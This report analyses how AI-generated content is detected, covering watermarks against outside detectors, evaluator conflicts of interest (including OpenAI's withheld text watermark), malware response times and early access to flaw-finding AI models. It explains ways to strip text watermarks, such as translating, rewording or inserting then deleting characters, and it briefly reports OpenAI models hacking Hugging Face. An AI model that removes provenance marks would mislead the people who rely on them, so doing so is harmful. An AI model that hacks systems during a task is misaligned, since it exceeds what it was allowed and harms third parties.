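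The result was striking but narrow, because Grover did well on the type of article it had learned to write. A year later, *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) described other research in which neither Grover nor the text generator GPT-2 could accurately detect fake product reviews, so the ability to generate text is evidently not enough to make a model a good detector.

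OpenAI had a similar experience with images. In May 2024 the company reported, in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, that a new classifier identified about 98% of images from its DALL·E 3 generator and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of non-AI images. It flagged only 5–10% of images from other companies' generators. This was partly intended, since OpenAI had designed it to recognise DALL·E 3, but anyone checking whether a picture was fake would have learned little from a negative result. Gowal and colleagues add that the classifier seemed fragile when people altered the images in certain ways.

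*Beyond Generation* (2026) removed the visible logo and the SynthID mark from images of faces that Gemini had generated, then asked Gemini to examine them. Gemini still recognised every one. However, removing the SynthID mark had probably exaggerated flaws in the images, so Gemini may have been detecting that damage.

Developers' clearest advantage is time, because they can train a detector on a new generator's output before anyone else sees it, while an outsider must usually wait for the release. After that, the outsider can generate as many examples as it can pay for. Hive's results show it had caught up with GPT-Image-2 within about three months of the launch. For trace-based detection, then, a developer could give outsiders most of what they need by sending them a large set of sample images a few weeks before release, without revealing anything about how the generator works.

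### Accuracy and coverage

As in the shared-detector example, a watermark detector's reach depends on c, the share of fakes that come from participating companies. If it recognises a share w of those, and an outside detector catches a share o of all fakes, the watermark detector catches more only when:

c > o / w

Suppose participating companies' generators make 60% of fakes, and a watermark detector recognises 99% of those and none of the rest. It catches about 59% of all fakes. An outside detector that catches 75% of all fakes does better overall, even though it is much less accurate on the watermarked ones. The watermark detector catches more only if participating companies' generators make more than about 76% of fakes (75/99).

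This threshold moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Marked fakes recognised (w) | All fakes caught by the outside detector (o) | Participation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 75% | 76% |
| 99% | 84%, as Hive managed in Ali's test | 85% |
| 99% | 13.5%, the best result in *LAION-Mobile* at a 5% false positive rate | 14% |
| 65%, as in Ali's later images | 75% | Impossible |
| 45%, as for Meta's cropped images | 75% | Impossible |

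In the last two rows, the watermark detector would do worse than the outside detector even if every company participated. The comparison depends heavily on the choice of outside detector, because Hive performs much better than the weakest research models.

Counting only the fakes caught is unfair to watermarks, however, because it ignores false alarms. Consider again a million images, of which 10,000 are fake:

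| Detector | Fakes caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, 60% participation, 0.1% false positive rate | 5,940 | 990 | 86% |
| Outside detector, 1% false positive rate | 7,500 | 9,900 | 43% |
| Outside detector, 5% false positive rate | 7,500 | 49,500 | 13% |

When few developers watermark their output, a watermark detector misses more fakes, but its positive results are hardly less trustworthy. An outside detector can catch fakes that carry no watermark, but it is more likely to flag genuine material by mistake. A platform choosing posts for review may therefore prefer the outside detector, while a newspaper making an accusation may prefer the watermark detector.

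The two detectors can be used together. If the outside detector with the 1% false positive rate examines only the images in which the portal finds no mark, and still catches 75% of the fakes among them, the pair catches about 8,985 of the 10,000 fakes. But it also raises nearly 11,000 false alarms, so only 45% of the images it flags are fake. Whoever runs the pair should report the two results separately, so that people can tell a confirmed watermark from a weaker suspicion.

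The gain may be smaller in practice, because the detectors often catch the same images. In Ali's sample, whenever OpenAI's page found a watermark in a fake, at least one outside detector had also flagged the image. The watermark was still useful as confirmation. When Ali counted an image as fake only if at least two of the four outside detectors agreed, they identified 178 of the 200 fakes, with four false alarms. Adding the watermark as a fifth detector raised this to 183 with no more false alarms. Counting an image as fake if any of the five flagged it would have found 196, but with 56 false alarms.

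Overall participation is also a poor guide to participation among harmful fakes, because people who intend to deceive can choose a generator from a company that doesn't participate. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 fakes, 900 are jokes and 100 are attempts at fraud. If 80% of the jokes but only 20% of the frauds are made with participating companies' tools, overall participation is 74%. A detector that recognises 99% of marked images would then catch about 733 fakes, but only about 20 of the 100 frauds. A government judging whether watermarks work should therefore measure coverage on fakes that have caused harm rather than on a random sample of AI-generated pictures.

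### Open-weight models

Open-weight models limit what watermarks can achieve, because users can remove the watermarking step. If unmarked images from open-weight models make up 30% of all fakes, a detector that recognises 99% of marked images catches only 69% of fakes, even if every other company participates. The outside detector still catches more, at 75%.

Publishing the decoder alongside the model would let everyone check for marks, but Gowal and colleagues warn that attackers could then study the decoder directly, making the marks particularly easy to remove. They regard security for open models as unfinished work. Cryptographic signatures that anyone can verify but only the developer can produce could make forgery harder, but they wouldn't help when a user never adds the mark.

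When a model's weights are open, outsiders have the same access as its developer. They can download the generator, make a million labelled examples, and use its inner workings to test how well it reconstructs a suspicious picture. With a closed model, they have to buy examples through the public product and usually can't look inside. The developer of an open model is therefore no better placed than anyone else to build the detector, and a specialist who covers many models at once may do it better. The hard part is keeping up with the modified versions that users make, because a detector trained on the original may not recognise them.

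It therefore makes sense to rely mainly on the developer's mark for closed models and on outside detectors for open ones. A system that receives a picture of unknown origin has to check for the mark and run an outside detector.

Fraudsters who can leave out a watermark can also evade detectors built by outsiders. If a detector is published, they can download it and keep adjusting a fake until it passes. An outside laboratory can keep its detector private to prevent this, as Google does with its decoder, but then the public cannot easily check the laboratory's accuracy claims either.

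## Whether owning or paying for a detector biases it

When the public cannot check a detector, it has to rely on whoever owns, pays for or sells that detector. A company that owns a generator may withhold a detector that would drive its customers away. An evaluator may go easy on the company that pays it. A firm that sells detectors may exaggerate how well they work. The evidence on these suspicions is uneven. The first rests on one well-documented decision by OpenAI, the second on a larger body of research from outside AI, and the third on an enforcement case against a single software company.

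### OpenAI's unreleased text watermark

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, recalls designing a text watermark at OpenAI in 2022. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then picking one at random. Aaronson's method replaces the random numbers with numbers that depend on a secret key:

1. For each possible next token, the program uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1.
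2. If p is the token's probability, the program picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p).
3. Later, someone with the key computes r again for each token in a finished text and adds up the values of −ln(1 − r).

The rule in step 2 picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it, so the writing gets no worse. Unmarked text scores an average of 1 per token. In marked text, a token that had one equally likely alternative scores an average of 1.5, because the rule favours high values of r. A token that the model was certain to choose still averages 1, so the watermark can't be detected in the answer to "2 + 2 =".

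Short marked texts are therefore hard to detect. Suppose a third of the tokens were 50/50 choices between two options, and the detector's threshold were set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages. At 200 tokens, marked passages average 233 points and the threshold is about 234, so the detector misses roughly half of them. At 400 tokens, the average is 467 and the threshold is about 448, so it catches about four in five.

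OpenAI built and tested the watermark but did not release it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content*, drawing on an August 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the tool was 99.9% effective according to internal documents. That figure means little without the passage length and the false positive rate, but it suggests that OpenAI's staff thought the tool worked.

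OpenAI had also run two surveys in April 2023, according to the Journal's account quoted in Willison (2024). In the first, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. The real loss would probably have been smaller, because people often say they will leave a product and then stay. Still, OpenAI had an estimate of the lost sales in the earlier incentive calculation before it decided.

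According to Aaronson, OpenAI's leaders worried mostly about customers leaving for a competitor that didn't watermark. Aaronson wanted the company to use the watermark, so he is not a neutral witness, but the survey makes his account more credible.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

In an August 2024 update to the post announcing its DALL·E 3 image classifier, OpenAI said it had put images, video and sound first because they posed higher risks. It gave three reasons for hesitating over text and did not mention losing customers.

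One was that people could evade the watermark. It survived paraphrasing well, but they could remove it by translating the text, having another AI model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. Aaronson agrees that removal is easy. But OpenAI had already started attaching origin records to its images, even though it acknowledged that people could remove those too, so ease of removal cannot fully explain why it treated text differently.

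OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. This could happen even if the detector never made a mistake, because a teacher who sees a correct result may still punish a student for legitimate help. However, withholding the watermark didn't protect these writers from detectors. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven outside detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language test. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled about 61% of the essays as AI-generated. A watermark detector would not make that particular mistake, because it doesn't depend on how simple or predictable the writing is.

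The remaining reason was that even a false positive rate OpenAI called low would produce many false alarms across a large volume of text. The company was considering signed metadata instead, which has no false positives but is lost when someone copies the text into a new document.

In January 2023, OpenAI released a free classifier for detecting AI-written text. In OpenAI's own tests, it caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. OpenAI therefore released a weak text detector but held back one that would often have caught its customers. This fits the commercial explanation, although the classifier's failure may also have made OpenAI more cautious.

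### Reasons for a developer to detect its own text

Developers have their own reasons to recognise AI-generated text, such as keeping it out of their training data. A watermark may also reveal copying by competitors. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on another model's watermarked output picks up traces of the watermark. They could detect these traces with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

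A company can get both benefits while keeping the detector to itself, but it has to watermark the text. OpenAI's leaders gave up these benefits for years by not watermarking ChatGPT's writing, which suggests that they valued them less than the customers they might lose. Google watermarked the text from its Gemini models but, as Aaronson complains, tightly restricted who could check for the watermark. This kept the private benefits and gave users little reason to leave, but it didn't much help the professors who had been asking Aaronson how to catch cheating.

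The people who most want a detector for AI-generated text are usually not the ones paying to generate the text. *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?* predicts that schools will adopt detectors early, because they have to vouch for their graduates and compete on how well they do so. A student who pays for ChatGPT may want its text to go undetected.

### What changed after the EU law

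The survey question described a rival without a watermark, but a law requiring every company to watermark its output would remove most such rivals. Aaronson had hoped that California would pass such a law, but the one it passed leaves out text, which the EU's AI Act covers.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced a watermark for future Claude models and gave compliance with the Act as the reason. OpenAI followed on 5 October, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

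| Company | Text it marks | Who can check for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Output of its Gemini text models | A restricted group, as of August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Output of new Claude models, worldwide | Anthropic promised a detection service |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and text from business customers elsewhere who opt in | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |

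Anthropic said it was marking text worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI limited its own watermark to one region and said this would give it room to learn.

OpenAI kept its detector off the public web because of missed watermarks and false alarms, and its published figures support some of that caution. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which offers less choice of words, and editing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%.

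OpenAI has been more open with media other than text. Its public checking page has covered images since May 2026 and sound since July, according to the company's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The difference may be because marks in text are easier to destroy, because people are more likely to hide that they used AI for an essay or a work report than for a picture, or both.

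The episode is good evidence that an owner will hold back a detector that could drive away customers. An insider's account, a survey and a change of policy once the law also applied to competitors all support this. But it is only one company's decision, and OpenAI's technical objections were real. The law also hasn't given teachers access to the detector.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

No one has run an experiment on whether AI evaluators are more lenient with companies that pay them. The closest evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where the law requires certain polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor.

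Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years. The other plants kept the old system. For the chosen plants:

- the researchers assigned auditors at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
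- engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard. Plants then cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much emissions varied between plants), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

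Because the plants under the new system were chosen at random, the change in rules is the only likely explanation for the difference. Some auditing firms also worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors. But the four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment or pooled payment would have achieved without the repeat measurements.

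Leniency is harder to catch in an AI evaluation than in a chimney reading. The Gujarat auditors reported a physical quantity with a legal limit, and an engineer could measure it again. An AI evaluator can produce a reassuring result without writing down a false number, for example by giving the model fewer attempts or spending less time on the prompts. Someone repeating the test would also need the same model version, safeguards and tools, so the developer would have to preserve them.

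There are also far fewer AI developers and evaluators than there were plants and auditors. If only three firms are qualified to do a job, random assignment still gives a company a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite. And a regulator looking for scores just below a danger threshold, as in Gujarat, would need years to collect enough to see a pattern.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

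A credit rating resembles an AI safety evaluation more closely, because it is an expert's judgment about a future risk. Kalkar and colleagues base their warning about issuer-pays on the 2008 financial crisis, when many things went wrong at once. A cleaner test came in 1974, when Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for its bond ratings and started charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its competitor Moody's had been charging issuers since 1970.

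Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, studied about 800 corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978 that both agencies had rated. They used Moody's as the benchmark, so that a general change in the economy would affect both sides of the comparison:

effect of the switch = (S&P − Moody's, after) − (S&P − Moody's, before)

Suppose S&P's average score rose from 15.0 before the switch to 15.4 after it, while Moody's rose from 15.3 to 15.4. These scores are invented, and a higher score means a safer bond. The estimated effect of the switch is S&P's increase of 0.4 minus Moody's increase of 0.1, which is 0.3.

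While investors paid for S&P's ratings, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase was limited to bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, which were those that would bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

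This study does not show that the higher ratings were wrong, because S&P may have been too strict when investors paid. It also lacked random assignment and covers one agency's change of business model. For AI, it supports a narrower conclusion than the Gujarat experiment does: professional judgments can become more favourable when the party being judged starts paying, even if nobody falsifies a measurement.

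In later research on credit ratings, the effect of competition between evaluators differed with who paid the competitor. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch, another agency paid by issuers, gained market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings that predicted default less well. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company tracked its credit risk more closely after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began covering that company.

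A government that encourages many AI evaluators to compete for developers' business might therefore get worse evaluations. One or two evaluators working for insurers or large customers could do more good, provided they had enough access. Bond investors do have an advantage over AI customers, because bonds default often enough to show which rating agency was right. Waiting for enough catastrophes to compare AI evaluators in the same way would be unacceptable.

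### Industry-funded medical research

Medical companies routinely pay for studies of their own products, which is similar to an AI company funding an evaluation of its model. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published the review.

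The review's findings are risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means an outcome was 27% more common among industry-funded studies, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry-funded against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results favoured the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
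| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the other studies favoured a product, about 64% of industry-funded studies would. The figure for harms, the closest parallel to dangerous capabilities, is too uncertain to support any conclusion.

Lundh and colleagues found that industry-funded studies were better at blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment) and found no difference in several other safeguards. They concluded that the standard checks for bias could not explain the favourable results of industry-funded studies.

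A sponsor can influence a well-run study by choosing the question. It might compare its drug with a weak alternative, use too low a dose of a competitor's drug, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. An AI company could similarly compare a new model with an old one that was already dangerous, or test the new model for a skill it obviously lacks. An auditor who checks only whether the company ran the test correctly would miss these problems.

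Part of the difference may arise because companies pay for trials mainly when they expect a product to work, so their products could deserve better results. The review can't measure how much of the difference this explains, because its studies were not randomly assigned to sponsors. But promising products do not explain the weaker agreement between results and conclusions. A regulator reading a developer's safety report should therefore look at the scores before the summary.

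### Workado's AI-text detector

A company that sells a detector has a financial interest in it, even if the company is independent of the capability's developer. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, announced a case against Workado, the seller of a tool called AI Content Detector. Workado had advertised the tool as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

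The agency's notice in the Federal Register (2025) says Workado claimed this accuracy for all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025) quotes the complaint, which says the model behind the tool was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, while Workado's website said it was trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays. Workado had not created or trained the model, and had not tested whether it worked as well on the marketing copy and other ordinary writing that customers submitted.

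A detector can score 98% on one type of text and do little better than chance on another, so the original number may not have been invented. But it was false to claim that it applied to all text. Most buyers could not have noticed, because they use a detector when they don't know who wrote a text. If it flags an honest student, the teacher can't tell from the result that it is wrong.

Workado settled, and the FTC later approved a final order that bars the company from advertising the accuracy of its AI detectors without competent and reliable evidence. No court ruled on the allegations, and one case chosen by a regulator cannot show how common such exaggeration is.

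Other sellers have done well in tests they did not run. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The best, made by the company Pangram, had error rates close to zero on medium-length and long passages. Aaronson sends colleagues who suspect cheating to Pangram for a first check. A seller whose detector works benefits when someone else publishes the error rates, because buyers can then tell it from a seller like Workado.

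### Choosing a safeguard

For leniency towards a paying client, the Gujarat experiment supports combining random assignment, pooled payment and repeat checks. A simple calculation shows why repeat checks would struggle alone. Let G be what an evaluator gains by being lenient, q the share of its work that somebody repeats, d the chance that a repeat exposes the leniency, and P the penalty. Honesty pays when:

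q × d × P > G

If a lenient report would bring an evaluator $300,000 in future business, someone repeats one job in five, and half of the repeats expose a problem, the penalty has to exceed $3 million to deter leniency. Few small evaluators could pay that. Random assignment and pooled payment reduce the gain from leniency, because the client can no longer reward the evaluator with more work. If the gain falls to $30,000, a penalty of just over $300,000 is enough, and losing a few future assignments might cost the evaluator that much.

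The pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose has most of these parts. Their oversight body would review randomly selected jobs, high-stakes jobs and jobs that drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. They would let a committee choose between qualified evaluators by rotation or competition, but the Gujarat results favour a lottery among them, which leaves less room for lobbying. A bonus for accuracy like Gujarat's would fit their rule that pay must not depend on the findings, but it requires a repeat measurement that everyone trusts.

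The bond-rating evidence supports changing who pays, and Xia's results support also getting a second opinion from someone the developer does not pay. Neither pooled payment nor repeat checks would solve the problem the Cochrane review points to if the developer still chose the test, because repeating an easy test produces the same reassuring result. Someone other than the developer has to set the question before the work starts, and the evaluator has to publish the results in full, including the disappointing ones.

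Published error rates are the best remedy for exaggerated accuracy claims, as long as they include both true and false positive rates and specify the kind of text, its length and the AI models that produced it. Checking an exaggeration as large as Workado's would take little work. If a detector classified 53 of 100 ordinary texts correctly, a tester could be confident that its true accuracy was below about 65%, far below the claimed 98%.

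None of these four safeguards would have made OpenAI release its watermark, because the company feared losing customers to competitors that didn't use one. That calls for a legal duty to watermark that applies to all the companies at the same time. The duty also has to cover access to the detector. Otherwise, companies could comply by marking their text while still deciding who may check it.

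## Who responds faster to new malware

A legal duty can oblige companies to offer a detector, but the detector also has to arrive in time. Speed matters most in computer security, where malicious software can spread around the world in a day. Response time has three stages:

response time = time to learn of the threat + time to make a detector or fix + time to get it to users

A detector recognises malware, while a patch repairs the flaw that lets it in. Suppose researchers take 20 days to discover an attack, the software's maker takes 10 days to write a patch, and users take 60 days to install it. Halving the time to write the patch would reduce the total from 90 days to 85, while halving the time to install it would reduce the total to 60.

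### How the antivirus industry divides the work

Criminals don't announce new malware, so antivirus companies learn of it mainly from their customers' machines, which send back suspicious files. No company sees everything, so these competitors have exchanged samples for decades. VirusTotal, a service that began in Spain in 2004 and now belongs to Google, runs each uploaded file through dozens of companies' scanners and shares the file with those companies. The Cyber Threat Alliance, which a group of American security companies started in 2014, requires members to contribute information as well as receive it.

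Sharing information about threats helps every company learn of them sooner. The companies then compete to write detectors that catch more malware and raise fewer false alarms. New detection rules reach users quickly because antivirus programs download them automatically, often several times a day.

Outside laboratories such as AV-TEST in Germany, AV-Comparatives in Austria and Virus Bulletin in Britain run antivirus products against recent malware and harmless files, then publish the detection rates and false alarms. Vendors pay for many of these tests, which creates the same conflict of interest as when bond issuers pay for their ratings. But customers soon tell a vendor when its product misses a common virus, while a bad bond may take years to default.

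In 2015 these three laboratories caught the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 gaming their tests. Qihoo had submitted versions of its program that used a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender. In the versions it offered in its main markets, Qihoo had turned that engine off and used its own. The laboratories said those versions gave users considerably less protection, and they withdrew the awards they had given Qihoo that year. The laboratories had measured accurately, but they had tested a product that most of Qihoo's customers did not have. A tester can avoid this by downloading the program as an ordinary customer would.

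Microsoft owns Windows and also sells protection for it. It repairs flaws in Windows, has included a free scanner since 2012, and sells more advanced tools to businesses. In January 2023 it said its security business had taken in more than $20 billion over the previous year. Microsoft is open to the usual criticism of firms that sell both a danger and its remedy, although the free scanner also protects people who would never have bought one. The more serious conflict is with competing security firms, because Microsoft decides how much of Windows their products can monitor.

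### Access to the Windows kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls everything else on the computer. A security program that runs in the kernel can watch for malware that hides from ordinary programs, but a mistake in its code can crash the whole machine.

In 2006 Microsoft was preparing Windows Vista, whose 64-bit versions blocked other companies' programs from modifying the kernel. Microsoft argued that such modifications made Windows unstable and that malware used the same techniques. McAfee and Symantec, the largest antivirus companies, replied that they would lose the ability to stop some attacks. They also suspected a commercial motive, because Microsoft had begun selling its own antivirus subscription that May. McAfee put its complaint in a full-page advertisement in the Financial Times, and the European Commission took an interest. Sophos, a British competitor,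 disagreed with the complaints and said its products did not need to modify the kernel.

That October, Microsoft promised its competitors official ways to get the information they needed, and it delivered them with an update to Vista in 2008. In 2009 it made a broader commitment to the European Commission that outside security products could use the same Windows interfaces as Microsoft's own. The compromise kept outside companies from modifying the kernel but let them run their own software inside it.

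The risk of that access became obvious on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its detection rules. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. By Microsoft's estimate, the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and airlines, hospitals and banks had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike had delivered the update to everyone at once because new detection rules are urgent. If it had sent the update to 1% of those machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, but everyone else would have waited an extra hour for the new rules.

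CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages. In June 2025 Microsoft announced a preview of a system that lets security products run outside the kernel, developed with CrowdStrike, Bitdefender, ESET and other vendors. Microsoft also began requiring partners in its antivirus programme to release updates gradually. These changes should make crashes rarer, but they revive the argument of 2006. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, warned in 2024 that security would suffer if only Microsoft could offer effective protection for Windows. Microsoft can best answer that concern by holding its own security products to the same limits.

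### A willing, a torn and a hostile developer

How quickly others can respond also depends on the developer's attitude, as three well-documented cases show.

FireEye, an American security company, tested its clients' defences with tools it had built to imitate real attackers. On 8 December 2020 it announced that hackers, probably working for a government, had stolen them. The same day it published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly detection rules that other companies could load into their own products, and a list of the known flaws that the tools exploited. Other security companies could not have done this so quickly, because they did not have the tools. FireEye also had commercial reasons to be open, since it sold protection and its reputation depended on how it handled the theft.

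FireEye's advantage covered only its own tools. Five days later it revealed that intruders had been using tampered updates from the software company SolarWinds to break into many organisations, including FireEye itself, and had gone unnoticed for months. Patches already existed for the flaws on FireEye's list, but the security firm Qualys still found millions of unpatched instances on its customers' machines.

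The US National Security Agency (NSA) has two conflicting duties, collecting foreign intelligence and helping to protect American systems. It found a flaw in Windows and built a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. According to a Washington Post investigation in May 2017, the agency used the tool for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, and the WannaCry ransomware, which used it to spread, broke out on 12 May.

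Users therefore had 59 days to install the patch. Many did not, and Europol estimated that WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The UK's National Audit Office found that it affected at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts and that simple precautions would have protected them. If the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, far fewer machines would have been unpatched by 2017. Former officials told the Post that the tool had produced exceptionally valuable intelligence, so the agency had a real reason to wait, but outsiders had no say in the decision and suffered much of the harm. The NSA has sometimes chosen to report flaws, as in January 2020, when it told Microsoft about another serious Windows flaw and publicly took credit.

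NSO Group, the Israeli spyware company, is a hostile developer, so outsiders had to expose its methods. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined a Saudi activist's iPhone in 2021 and found traces of an attack that it attributed to NSO. It sent the evidence to Apple on 7 September, and Apple released a patch for the flaw on 13 September. Citizen Lab believed NSO had been using the flaw since at least February.

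| | FireEye's tools | EternalBlue | NSO's iPhone attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's attitude | Willing | Torn | Hostile |
| Who alerted defenders | FireEye | The NSA, after years of use | Citizen Lab |
| Who made the detector or fix | FireEye | Microsoft | Apple |
| Timing | Detection rules came with the announcement | Patch came 59 days before WannaCry | Patch came 6 days after the report and about seven months after the first known use |

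A willing developer can almost eliminate the time needed to learn of the threat and build a detector. With a hostile developer, nearly all the delay comes before anyone finds the attack, so the best investment is in the people who examine victims' devices. A torn developer is the hardest to plan for, because it knows everything a willing one knows but may keep it secret for years. In all three cases, defenders also depended on the maker of the vulnerable software, because only the maker could fix it for everyone.

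### Early access to AI models that find flaws

AI laboratories whose models can find software flaws have mostly presented themselves as willing to help defenders. They give defenders access to a model, or to its strongest abilities, before everyone else. Attackers will eventually get similar models, so this head start helps only if defenders fix their software first.

Anthropic chooses which defenders take part in Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Two months later, it added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, to the original 50 or so, according to a summary in Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

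OpenAI has relied more on checking who its users are. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests from approved users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Users must prove their identity, and OpenAI still forbids them to create malware or to test systems without permission. The company also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reports that by the end of April OpenAI planned to extend the programme to governments "at every level".

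According to SecurityBrief US, OpenAI argues that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. This principle is attractive but becomes harder to apply as models grow more dangerous. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company would at first limit the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, which is closer to Anthropic's approach.

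### Who lacks early access

Anthropic's selection favours organisations whose software many others use. This is efficient because one fix by Microsoft or Cisco can protect millions of customers who never use the model. The selection does less for a hospital with old medical devices or software written by a former employee, since no Glasswing partner is responsible for fixing them.

OpenAI's checks admit more people, but an independent researcher may find it harder to pass them. A small organisation, such as a water company with no security staff, could pass the checks and still have nobody who knows how to use the model. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes OpenAI's Daybreak partner programme, which lets approved security companies use GPT-5.5 in the products they sell. This is a better way to reach small organisations, because customers can benefit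 without applying for anything. The antivirus industry has always reached them this way.

Governments need access for another reason, to check what the models can do. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

The organisations without access may not have long before attackers catch up. The AI Security Institute found that leading closed models were four to seven months ahead of open-weight models. If Mythos Preview had the same lead, the head start that began in April would have ended between August and November. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the letter listed hospitals and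 water treatment plants among the likely targets. Many signatories sell security products or AI models, so the warning also served their interests, but it matches the institute's estimate.

Developers do not always respond quickly when their own models cause trouble. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

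### What Project Glasswing has achieved

Strong evidence shows that these models speed up the search for flaws. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the common view that Mythos is better at this than other models, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he also objects that Anthropic asks for trust without releasing the details. Mozilla's result is evidence against his first point, at least as far as Anthropic's earlier model is concerned. But the two counts come from different versions of the browser, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

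How quickly a flaw is repaired depends on who owns the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, companies used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says they moved this fast largely because they could fix their own code. Open-source software often depends on volunteers, who must read a report, confirm the problem and find time to repair it. By May, outside firms and Anthropic had checked little more than a quarter of the 6,202 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated serious, and Anthropic had yet to tell maintainers about 827 confirmed serious flaws.

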